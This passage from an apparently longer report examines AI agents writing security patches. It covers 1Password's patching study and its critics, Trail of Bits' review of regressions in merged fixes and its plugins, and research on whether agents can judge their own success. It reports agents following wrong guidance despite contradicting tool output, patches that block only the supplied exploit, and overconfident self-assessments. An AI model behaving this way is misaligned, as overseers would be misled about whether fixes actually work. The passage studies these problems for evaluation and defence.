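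The models worked in three modes: they wrote a patch in one go, could revise it with help from a validator, or explored the code freely. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability that varied in style, detail and accuracy. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, producing 540 patches per vulnerability. This gave 6,480 patches in total, or 6,080 after excluding the 400 flagged attempts.

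### Clean, harmful and fragile fixes

The study sorted the patches into five classes. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives separate shares for the first two and a combined share of 53.9% for the other three. The last three rows below are calculated from that total and two figures in 山下 (Yamashita)'s Japanese article on the study, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (2026).

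| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open | about 49% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but added a new one | about 2% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | about 2% |

The second class contains the kind of regressions that PatchBench's behaviour check catches. Some patches rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. Others replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones, which lets through anything the list's author did not think of.

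News reports sometimes combined the classes. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported that 47% of patches fixed the flaw "without introducing new problems". That figure is close to the sum of the first two classes, so it seems to include fixes that broke something else.

Even patches in the first two classes could be fragile. More than a third of them blocked the attacker's route to a dangerous piece of code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, the dangerous code was an evaluator that runs short expressions as commands, and an attacker could insert malicious text into an expression. Both models often "escaped" certain characters in the user's text, marking them so that the evaluator would treat them as ordinary text. This could block the malicious text in the PoC, but other malicious text might still get through. A correct fix would replace the evaluator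 with a restricted one that cannot run harmful commands.

1Password said in August on its *Off-by-1 Labs* page that 17% of the patches fixed the vulnerability robustly. Two thirds of 26% is about 17%, so this figure apparently leaves out both the fragile fixes and those that changed behaviour.

### The effect of wrong guidance

Some prompts described the cause of the flaw and how to fix it, and some of those descriptions were deliberately wrong. 1Password revised the study on October 26, and the published results differ between versions. Hoodlet is an author of only the original. The paper's new title specifies "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the company's web page now focuses on how the quality of the information affects the patches.

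| Information in the prompt | Figure | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guidance | 65.0% | Original | "Fix rate" |
| Wrong guidance | 15.2% | Original | "Fix rate" |
| Carefully checked, correct guidance | 31% | Revised web page | Clean fixes |
| Wrong cause or wrong fix | 15% | Revised web page | Clean fixes |
| No suggested fix | 24.7% | Revised paper | Clean fixes |
| Plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% | Revised paper | Clean fixes |

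The first two figures appear in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post by Davi Ottenheimer that attacked the original study. The last two come from Yamashita's article on the revised paper.

Both versions of the paper have the same 6,080 patches and the same headline split, so the drop from 65% to 31% does not mean that the models did worse in a second test. The older figure most likely counts every patch that closed the vulnerability, including those that changed the program's behaviour, which would also explain why wrong guidance scores 15.2% in the original paper and 7.4% in the revised one. The 15% on the web page is probably a different measure that happens to be close to 15.2%, since it covers prompts that were wrong about the cause as well as those that were wrong about the fix.

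By the revised figures, a wrong suggestion did more harm than a correct one did good. Correct guidance raised the clean-fix rate by about 6 points compared with no suggested fix, while a plausible wrong fix lowered it by about 17. This matters in a pipeline, where the patching agent often gets its explanation of the flaw from an earlier stage. Suppose that stage suggests a correct fix in a share *q* of cases and a plausible wrong one in the rest. The clean-fix rate would be

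31*q* + 7.4(1 − *q*)

percent, which exceeds 24.7% only if *q* is above about 73%. An overseer whose triage agent is right less often than that would do better to pass on the bug report without a suggested fix. The threshold is approximate, since it rests on six vulnerabilities and on grades that models assigned.

Agents sometimes followed the bad advice even after their own tools returned contradictory information. Yamashita reports that the researchers suspect automated environments make models more likely to agree with their instructions.

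### Trail of Bits' objections to the conditions

In a critique published on September 15, Trail of Bits argued that the 26% figure mixes ordinary repair attempts with trials in which agents had little chance of success. Two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. One of the three modes, with 36% of the data, did not let the agent build or run the program. Both models ran at their tools' default reasoning settings (medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8), and the researchers did not measure whether more reasoning would help.

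1Password replies that it modelled constraints developers might plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken advice. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the agents could produce.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much each objection matters. If the wrong-fix prompts had a clean-fix rate of 15%, removing them would raise the overall rate from 26% to about 29%. The ban on testing could matter more. If agents had produced no clean fixes without testing, their rate in the other two modes would have been about 41%. The real rate was probably lower, because an agent can sometimes write a correct patch without running it. These data are not enough to calculate the effect of the reasoning settings. In PatchBench, raising the spending limit fivefold increased Codex's solve rate by only 2.3 points, although a spending limit is not the same as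 a reasoning setting.

Testing models with wrong advice is reasonable, since real bug reports are sometimes wrong. But the researchers chose how often to give it, and the headline rate depends on that choice. If four of the nine prompts had been misleading, the rate would have been lower with the same models. 1Password partly answers this objection on its revised page by reporting results for correct and incorrect information separately.

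Trail of Bits also found that the instructions conflicted with the grading. Agents that received a PoC were told to stop once their patch blocked it, but the graders also looked for other ways to reach the same flaw. An overseer does need a patch that blocks all of them. However, an agent that stopped when the PoC failed was following its instructions, so some of these failures may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

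The number and choice of vulnerabilities limit the result further. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities, and Trail of Bits calculated a standard error of about nine percentage points for their average. If the six were a random sample of complex vulnerabilities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 49%. Writing another thousand patches for each would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only six vulnerabilities. They were also chosen for their difficulty, so even a precise average would not describe everyday repairs.

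### Models grading their own patches

Ottenheimer mainly objects that the models under test were also the graders, which the original paper confirms. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they judged their own work. They also flagged disagreements for human review.

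Averaging helps if one model is too generous and the other too strict, but it cannot remove a mistake that both make. The two models disagreed about the outcome of 36.8% of the patches. In the cases that people reviewed, the automatic grade matched the human grade 65.9% of the time across the five classes. Ottenheimer concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three.

That is a fair description of the five-way grades, but the graders did better on the most important question. They agreed with people 87.7% of the time on whether a patch had fixed the original vulnerability, and 70.5% of the time on whether it had introduced new bugs. The graders judged that 48.5% of patches fixed the vulnerability. If the other 12.3% of their judgements were errors, equally likely whether or not the patch worked, the corrected figure would be 48.0%, because the errors would nearly cancel out. So the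 finding that about half the patches left the vulnerability open is more reliable than the 26% figure, which also depends on judging every change in behaviour.

Some known errors did not cancel out. The graders treated each official fix as correct, but the first official fix for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error (counting one too many or one too few), which the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. The researchers compared the AI patches with the corrected code and found the same error in 248 of them. The graders had caught only 24 of these. Adding the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had called all 224 clean, no longer counting them as clean would lower the clean-fix rate from 26% to about 22%.

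The Chrome grades had a similar problem. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code without removing it, and the graders accepted many of these as clean. Trail of Bits found the opposite error in 8% of the ActiveMQ verdicts, where graders had counted an intended change in behaviour as a regression. Roughly a sixth of the patches were for ActiveMQ, so correcting those verdicts could raise the clean-fix rate by little more than one percentage point.

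The Linux and Chrome errors therefore made the models look better than they were. They support Ottenheimer's claim that the published percentages are unreliable, but they also strengthen 1Password's conclusion that many of the patches were defective. He accuses the company of disinformation because the researchers knew about these errors and published the headline figures anyway. But they described the errors in the same paper, and 1Password released all 6,480 patches so others could check them. He also wrongly says that the abstract contains the 26% figure, when the original abstract refers only to a "low rate" of success. The company's announcement did lead with the percentages, and Ottenheimer says it left out the 65.9% agreement rate.

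The study measured how well models write patches, so Ottenheimer goes too far when he describes it as a study of whether models can verify patches. But it did produce some evidence on verification. The graders missed nine tenths of the Linux errors when the reference patch contained the same mistake. An overseer who gives an AI reviewer a reference patch needs to check that patch first.

### The missing human baseline

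Ottenheimer also objects that the 26% "is compared to nothing", and he is right that the study has no human baseline. The researchers did not ask programmers to fix the six vulnerabilities under the same conditions. They graded against the official patches, so human work counted as correct by definition, even the faulty Linux fix.

He proposes a human success rate of zero out of two. The Linux developers' first fix was defective, and so was a maintainer's fix for freenginx, a web server the paper examines in a separate case study. Two examples are far too few to estimate a rate.

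Trail of Bits reviewed a much larger sample from its consulting work, covering developers' first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities that its engineers had reported in 236 security assessments between 2024 and 2026. It found that 283 of the fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because developers sometimes corrected a patch after an informal conversation, before the formal review.

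The models left the vulnerability open about four times as often, in 51.5% of cases. But the developers maintained the software, had detailed reports from security engineers and worked on flaws that were not all complex. None of them was deliberately given the wrong fix. Trail of Bits cautions that a direct comparison would require the same tasks and working conditions. Given its figure, an overseer should still not assume that a human patch is correct, even when the programmer knows the code well.

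### Suha Hussain on research standards

Suha Hussain, an AI security researcher, raises different problems in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026). She criticises the paper for claiming there was "very little prior work" in its area while citing only 19 sources, most of them company blog posts. By her count, the *PatchBench* paper, which appeared at about the same time, cites 73.

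The claim about prior work was at least overstated. Meta (2025) had already released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI-written fixes to crashes found by fuzzing, and Al-Maamari published his analysis of 319 Java patches in March 2026, two months before the 1Password study began. The study did have some less common features, such as very recent vulnerabilities and deliberately wrong prompts.

Hussain also lists arithmetic mistakes, inconsistencies in the text and a diagram missing the asterisks its caption mentions. She objects that the paper called comments from three people in the industry "peer review", when readers would expect the formal process that academic journals and conferences use. On its current page, 1Password says only that these people "reviewed the research".

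The original paper and the current web page even differ on what the researchers expected. In the paper, they correctly predicted that the models would fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. According to the web page, they predicted a success rate above 67%, which proved wrong.

Hussain called for a correction or retraction, and 1Password issued its revision about a month later. Her criticisms are a reason to check the paper's claims carefully, but they do not show that the models wrote better patches than the study reported. She does not claim that they did, and argues that a critic can show that a result is unsupported without finding the right answer.

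### Commercial interests

1Password used the study to launch Off-by-1 Labs, and a striking result brought the new team publicity. Trail of Bits and OpenAI jointly run Patch the Planet, a programme that uses agents to fix open-source software, and one of the two models in the study was OpenAI's. Trail of Bits mentions the partnership in its reply. The paper also criticised a Patch the Planet fix for freenginx. Trail of Bits agreed with the criticism and has found regressions in some of its other patches.

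According to Hussain, the study's three authors all worked at Trail of Bits in their previous jobs, and she used to work there too.

These interests are a reason to look closely at how each side chose its headline figure. They matter less for the counts, because Trail of Bits calculated its 86% from data 1Password released, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

### How both 26% and 86% can be accurate

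The two percentages count different patches and use different tests of success.

| | 1Password's 26% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080 | 3,067 |
| Prompts that told agents to apply the wrong fix | Included | Excluded |
| Trials in which agents could not run code | Included | Excluded |
| Test of success | Closes all known routes to the flaw without harmful changes | Blocks the supplied exploit |
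| Basis for the verdict | Grades from two models | Recorded test results |

Trail of Bits counted 2,634 successes in its 3,067 trials, or 86%. The better working conditions in those trials cannot explain the whole difference from the 26% clean-fix rate in the full set, which amounts to about 1,580 clean fixes. Even if all of them had come from the 3,067 trials, the clean-fix rate there would have been only 52%. At least 1,050 of the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit, or 40%, must therefore have had some other fault in the graders' view. The true number is probably higher, since some of the clean fixes must have come from the other trials.

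The 86% therefore measures apparent success, and Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove a complete repair. The 26% is meant to measure actual success, but it depends on unreliable graders and on how often the researchers made the task harder. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler calls the 86% far too generous and notes that news summaries of the 26% often omitted that the study covered only complex vulnerabilities.

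An overseer can't tell from either figure how often an agent will correctly fix an ordinary vulnerability. The figures also don't cover the latest models. CyberScoop pointed out in August that the study had not included Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies behind both models have released newer ones since then.

The study also leaves open whether AI patches save work. Writing and validating a patch cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so at the 26% rate each clean fix would cost roughly $8 to $11 to generate. Someone would then have to pick it out from about four candidates. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one, but they did not measure how long reviews took. Trail of Bits recommends comparing developers who work with and without agents on similar tasks,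 and recording how much review and revision each patch needs before it is correct.

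## Patch the Planet: regressions in merged fixes and a workflow that checks each step

The 1Password study graded patches exactly as the models wrote them. In Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits and OpenAI began in June 2026, people check the patches twice before users get them. A Trail of Bits engineer directs the agents, sorts their findings and submits fixes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. In October, Trail of Bits reviewed its merged patches and found 21 regressions that both the engineers and the maintainers had missed. It also published two tools for catching such mistakes earlier.

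### Engineers directing agents

Each project gets an engineer for a week, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. The engineers use OpenAI's Codex with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. They give an agent a goal and sometimes leave the method open. When the goal was to find remotely exploitable flaws in the compression library zlib, the agent built a set of fuzzing programs in under a day. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* estimates that a specialist would have needed two to three weeks. The engineers also had Codex compare cryptographic libraries, since two programs that follow the same standard should usually give the same answers.

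The first week covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. It produced 64 public pull requests and 51 public bug reports. By June 22, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and fixed 19 of the reported bugs. The full output was larger because several projects take security reports privately.

Maintainers wrote nine of the 37 merged changes themselves after the engineers reported the problems, according to an itemised list from Trail of Bits (2026). The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, wrote and merged eight of the nine within hours. Go's maintainers asked for bug reports without patches.

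After that week, Trail of Bits called finding bugs "the easy part" and said the demanding work had moved to confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches maintainers would accept. Its later running total, which covers 72 codebases, fits that description.

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No patch written yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
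| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Two thirds of the issues still had no patch. The programme was finding issues faster than it could fix them, even with its own engineers, and most of the backlog was at the patch-writing stage, before maintainers had anything to review. The total has no category for patches that maintainers rejected, so the 472 merged out of 679 written do not give an acceptance rate.

By October other companies were taking part. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and PHP's maintainers led the repair, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

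### Twenty-one regressions

In September, in the same post that criticised 1Password's benchmark, Trail of Bits acknowledged regressions in some of its own patches. It then reviewed every patch its engineers had written and maintainers had merged, more than 130 pull requests in total. It confirmed 21 regressions, none of which broke a security protection. Sixteen affected what the software did, one affected its performance, and four affected how developers build or test it.

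The 21 regressions found were in at most about 16% of the pull requests, or a smaller share if some pull requests contained more than one. The review may have missed others, so 21 is a minimum. It also covered only new defects, so it would not have counted a patch that left part of a vulnerability open.

To review the patches, an agent first looked for behaviour that each one might have broken. It then tried to confirm each suspicion by running a PoC, here an input that demonstrates the suspected regression, on the program before and after the change. Finally, an engineer examined the results. In a single run, the engineers confirmed 21 of 58 candidates, a precision of about 36%.

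A PoC for each candidate did not prevent false alarms, probably because a PoC can show that a program's behaviour has changed but not whether the old behaviour was right. Trail of Bits counts a change as a regression only if it breaks correct, supported behaviour in a way a real user or attacker could encounter. Suppose the photo viewer sets aside memory for only 100 characters of caption, and a patch makes it reject anything longer. A PoC could show that a 101-character caption used to appear and no longer does, but that caption had worked only by luck, and the developers may want it rejected.

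### The cost of false alarms

Trail of Bits did not report how long the engineers spent on the 58 candidates. In its backporting work, a straightforward patch takes about 30 minutes of human attention to prepare and review. If each candidate took as long, the engineers would have spent 29 hours, including 18.5 on false alarms. Each real regression would have taken about 83 minutes to find. That is worthwhile if the regression would otherwise reach thousands of users, but at a precision of 10%, finding each one would take five hours.

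Repeating the search helps less than it might seem, because agents try different approaches each time and every run produces new candidates for someone to sort. If a second run added 40 candidates and five were real, each additional regression would take four hours of sorting to find. The five might still be worth finding, but an overseer with a fixed number of reviewers would have to take those hours from other work.

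The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had similar trouble with agents that look for vulnerabilities. Its *triage is the product* (2026) says that most candidates are wrong, duplicates or outside the project's scope. Agents write up the worthless ones as quickly and confidently as the real ones, so the foundation wants automatic checks to reject bad candidates before people read them. It also keeps a list of issues it has already fixed or rejected, because agents otherwise keep reporting them.

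### Why 16% is not a benchmark failure rate

Expert supervision may remove many of the failures, but comparing the 16% with a headline such as eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* does not establish how many.

The share of merged patches that are faulty depends on both the agents and the reviewers, so it can't be used to measure the reliability of either one alone. Suppose agents write 200 patches, half of them faulty, and reviewers reject 80 of the faulty ones. Maintainers would merge 120 patches, of which 20, or 17%, would be faulty. The rate would be the same if agents wrote 120 patches, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers caught nothing. People also edit patches before merging them. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the patches had needed only "minor tweaks", and any mistakes those tweaks removed would not appear in the review.

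The two figures also count different failures. The most common failure in 1Password's study was leaving the vulnerability open, which the review of merged patches did not count. The study's closest equivalent to a regression was the 20.1% of patches that closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the program's behaviour. Even that comparison would be misleading, because 1Password chose six complex vulnerabilities, while Patch the Planet's pull requests include much simpler work. Changes merged in the first week included an automatic security scan for python.org's build system and a new feature for a Rust library of large-number arithmetic.

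Finally, benchmarks apply a fixed set of checks, whereas the review depended on which problems an agent looked for. Trail of Bits could measure what supervision adds by saving the agent's first draft of each patch and searching it and the merged version for regressions in the same way.

### Evidence that the next step can check

Trail of Bits concluded from the review that it needed a standard way to write patches, so that every patch went through the same checks, and a standard way to find regressions, with written rules for what counts as one. On October 21 it published two plugins, which are packages of instructions that a coding agent can load. Patching-bugs writes and tests fixes, and regression-hunt looks for behaviour that a change has broken. Both draw on the review and on thousands of Codex sessions in which the company's engineers had written patches.

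The instructions are deliberately short. They describe what the engineers consider a good patch or a real regression and leave much of the method to the agent. Engineers can also run individual steps on their own.

Each step has to receive and return its results in a fixed format. Suppose a patch to the photo viewer was supposed to reject captions longer than 100 characters but also rejects those of exactly 100. The record might contain these entries:

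| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The patched viewer rejects 100-character captions |
| Code revision | The exact version of the code that the agent tested |
| Required check | Open a photo with a 100-character caption |
| Raw evidence | The error message that the viewer produced |
| Open questions | Did the viewer officially support 100 characters? |

An agent at the next step can open the same photo in the same version and see whether the error appears. With only a summary saying that the patch broke captions, it would have to trust the summary or start the investigation again. The format also makes missing evidence easy to notice, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence is relevant. An agent could fill in every field correctly for a check that tests the wrong thing.

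Both plugins require a live PoC for every claim that a bug exists, that a patch fixes it, or that a patch has caused a regression. For a PoC to be live, the agent must build and run the actual program and reach the code as a user would. In the photo viewer, it would have to open a photo rather than directly call the internal function that copies captions, because a direct call might pass in a value that the rest of the viewer would never allow. If a step cannot produce a live PoC, its result is inconclusive. This rule should remove many imaginary problems, but it also makes real ones harder to confirm when they occur only with unusual hardware or settings.

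### How regression-hunt works

The plugin has four steps:

1. An agent starts from the lines that the patch changed, finds the code that uses them and follows it to the parts of the program that users can reach. It lists the behaviour that the patch may have broken. For the photo viewer, this would lead from the new length check to the command that opens a photo.
2. The agent tries to reproduce each suspected regression on a running copy of the program.
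3. An agent with fresh context repeats the PoC on the running program.
4. An adjudicating agent examines the results of all the earlier steps and decides whether they prove a regression.

An agent's context is the text its model is given, including its earlier reasoning and the output of its commands. After an hour of investigation, an agent may have changed a setting that the PoC depends on or be treating an early guess as a fact. An agent with fresh context starts without that history. If the PoC works only because of the changed setting, the replay on a clean copy should fail.

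The replay does not test whether the agents interpret the result correctly. If the viewer rejects a 101-character caption, both agents will see the rejection and may wrongly call it a regression. A fresh context does not change the model, so both agents may have the same misunderstanding.

The adjudicating agent must rule out several other explanations before the plugin reports a regression. The problem might have existed before the patch, or the patch might have exposed an older fault that had never caused trouble. The patch might also have failed to fix the original bug completely, which is serious but not a regression. If the agent lacks enough evidence against any of these explanations, the regression goes unconfirmed.

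Its decisions depend on knowing what the project supports. Maintainers can supply a threat model, a document describing what the software must protect, which users and inputs it trusts, and which configurations it supports. The plugin gives this document to the agent at every step. Trail of Bits had found in the first week that models tended to rate every bug as critical without explicit guidance, and that the security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false alarms. A threat model puts some of the maintainers' knowledge into the pipeline before reports arrive, but someone has to write it and keep it current.

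### How patching-bugs works

The patching plugin reproduces the reported bug on a running copy of the program and develops a fix. It also arranges an independent review to find faults in the patch and requires a run of regression-hunt. Maintainers can supply guidelines on how to build and test their software, how large a fix should be and where it should go.

To show that the patch itself stopped the bug, the plugin runs the same PoC three times:

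| Version of the program | Required result | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The bug appears | The PoC does not demonstrate the bug |
| Patched | The bug does not appear | The patch does not stop it |
| Patch completely removed | The bug appears again | Something else had stopped it |

The third run guards against crediting the patch for the effect of some other change, which is an easy mistake when an agent works on a program for a long time. For example, the agent might update another library while preparing its patch, and that update might stop the photo viewer from crashing. The first two runs would make the patch look successful. In the third run, the agent would remove the patch but keep the updated library, and the viewer would still not crash, showing that the patch was not responsible.

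It also gives some protection against a PoC that works only some of the time. Suppose the PoC crashes the viewer in half of all runs and the patch does nothing. A crash followed by a clean run would occur by chance 25% of the time. Requiring another crash after the clean run would lower that to 12.5%, which is still too often. If the agent ran the patched version five times and required five clean runs, the chance would fall below 1%.

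Passing all three runs does not make a patch correct. The bad mruby patch described earlier would pass, because the original program crashes on the PoC, the patched one does not, and the crash returns when someone removes the patch. The plugin therefore also tells the agent to identify the security invariant (a rule that must always hold) that the bug violates, and to repair that. In mruby, the compiler and the virtual machine must agree on how to pass arguments, so an agent that followed this instruction properly would look for where they disagree and correct the compiler. In the photo viewer, no caption may exceed the memory set aside for it, which would rule out a patch that blocks only captions of exactly 5,000 characters.

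This instruction addresses the most common weakness in PatchBench's results, but it only guides the agent and doesn't test the patch. An agent can name the wrong invariant, or name the right one and repair only part of the code that violates it. Someone would still need to test the patch on other inputs that trigger the same flaw.

### Fewer false alarms, at a cost

Trail of Bits tested regression-hunt on the 21 regressions from its review and compared it with Codex running without the plugin, prompted only to "review the PR for regressions." The plugin produced 25% fewer false positives, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 38%. It also classified an unreported number of the known regressions as borderline, because it had found a possible problem but not enough evidence to confirm it.

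That number matters, because a tool can reduce false reports simply by reporting less. Suppose the ordinary agent produced the same results as the original review, with 21 real regressions and 37 false alarms. Reducing the false alarms by 25% would leave about 28. The precision would then depend on how many real regressions the plugin confirmed:

| Case | Real regressions confirmed | False alarms | Precision |
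|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 21 | 37 | 36% |
| Plugin confirms all 21 | 21 | 28 | 43% |
| Plugin confirms 16 | 16 | 28 | 36% |
| Plugin confirms 12 | 12 | 28 | 30% |

If the plugin lost about a quarter of the real regressions, an engineer reading its reports would find fewer real regressions, but in the same proportion as before. If it lost more than that, each report would be less likely to describe a real regression. The published result therefore shows that the plugin saves some reading time, but not that its reports are more trustworthy.

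An engineer can settle a borderline case by hand, but each one uses up some of the time the plugin saved. An overseer who ignored them all would let some known regressions through. The right choice depends on the software. Maintainers of software that controls medical equipment might want to read every borderline case, while volunteers who maintain a small game might read only the confirmed cases. Trail of Bits plans to let maintainers loosen the rules if they are willing to accept more false alarms to find more regressions.

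The plugin may also do better on these 21 regressions than on regressions from other patches, because the review that supplied them had helped to shape the plugin. An agent originally found all 21, so the set probably contains few of the kinds that agents overlook. The one-sentence prompt was a weak baseline, so some of the improvement might come from any reasonably detailed instructions. A stronger test would use new patches from other developers, with regressions that users had reported, and would include published counts of confirmed, borderline and missed cases for both agents.

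There is less evidence for patching-bugs. When Trail of Bits released it, the company was still building a test of whether its patches fix the reported bug and variants of it without causing regressions. The company's blog had published no results by December 1. The company was also examining records of its engineers' sessions to see which required steps Codex skips and where its evidence is weakest. Until the company reports results, an overseer who uses the plugin should check that the agent ran all three parts of the proof and review the patch as carefully as any other.

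## Can agents tell when they have succeeded?

Most maintainers don't have time to check every patch with the same care. If an agent's confidence scores matched the quality of its work, an overseer could accept the high-scoring outputs and spend the time checking the rest. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the scores were usually much too high, and on coding tasks they were often only a little better than chance at separating good work from bad.

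### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask an agent for one. Asking before the work starts could help an overseer avoid a hopeless attempt. Asking partway through could help them stop a run that is going wrong, and asking afterwards could show which patches need human review. The overseer can ask the agent that does the work or a separate agent that runs the same model.

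Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. A high probability means the model had no close alternative for that token, not that the patch is correct. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, compared this method with asking the model directly, using code that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had written for security-sensitive tasks. Token probabilities overstated the chance that the code was secure by about 80 percentage points for both models. The models' own answers overstated it by about 46 and 24 points, respectively.

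### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if outputs with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − c_b|

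N is the number of outputs, n_b is the number in group b, s_b is the share of outputs in group b that succeeded, and c_b is the average stated confidence for that group.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all outputs, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the stated confidence separates successes from failures.

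Discrimination depends only on how the scores rank successes relative to failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose an agent writes ten patches. It states 90% confidence in five of them, of which three are correct, and 50% confidence in the other five, of which two are correct. The table compares these confidence levels with a constant 50% for every patch.

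| Measure | Agent's scores | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Giving every patch a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half the patches are correct, and it has a better Brier score than the agent's own scores. But it doesn't help an overseer choose which patches to review. The agent's scores are too high, but they still carry some information about which patches are correct.

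### One threshold for two stages

An agent can be well calibrated over a whole job but badly calibrated at every stage. Suppose an agent reports 100 vulnerabilities and writes 100 patches, each with a stated confidence of 60% or 80%.

| Stage | Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Detection | 80% | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Fixing | 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
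| Fixing | 80% | 50 | 32 | 64% |

The agent is right on 60 of the 100 outputs to which it assigns 60% confidence and on 80 of the 100 to which it assigns 80%, so its calibration error for the whole job is zero. The error for each stage alone is 0.18, because the agent is underconfident in its findings and overconfident in its patches.

An overseer who accepts everything with a confidence of at least 70% would accept 18 bad patches and discard 40 real vulnerabilities. The discarded findings would be right more often (80%) than the accepted patches (64%). An overseer who knew these rates and wanted to accept only outputs with at least a 70% chance of being right would accept every finding and review every patch.

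### Before the work and after it

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of agents' self-assessment on coding. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and separate agents running the same models estimated how likely each attempt was to succeed. One agent gave its estimate before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it. Another reviewed the finished patch. A third also saw the patch but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

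| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

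Every average estimate was too high. Some of the gap may come from broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI estimates make up about 30% of the benchmark. But even if the tests for all of those tasks had wrongly rejected a correct patch, the actual success rates would have been at most about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the ordinary reviewers' estimates. Incorrect pass/fail results also push AUROC towards 0.5, so the agents may rank patches somewhat better than the table suggests.

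Other benchmarks show the same overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All of the models predicted too many successes, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. Newer models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

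In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, predictions made without seeing the patch ranked the attempts slightly better than reviews of the finished patch for all three models, even though the reviewers had more information. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The predicting agent gave it a 45% chance of success because the right setting name would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewing agent saw code that looked sensible and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

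*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes overconfidence to agents justifying actions they have already committed to. That cannot fully explain the overconfidence here, because the reviewing agents had not written the patches. Seeing a plausible patch seems to be enough to raise an agent's estimate of success.

Predictions and reviews can still be useful together, because they catch different failures. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested both on 174 bugs that people had reported in Google's code. Before the repair agent started, a model estimated its chance of success from the bug report alone. After the agent wrote a patch, the system ran the available tests, and a model described what a correct fix should do and compared the patch with that description.

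| Filter | Share of remaining patches that fixed the bug |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Prediction before the work | 21% |
| Tests and review afterwards | 29% |
| Both | 35% |
| Both, with stricter thresholds | 53% |

The tests account for some of the improvement, so these figures do not measure the model's judgement alone. The stricter thresholds also left developers with patches for fewer bugs. An overseer with few reviewers may find that worthwhile, but someone still has to fix the bugs that the system skips.

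### Asking for faults

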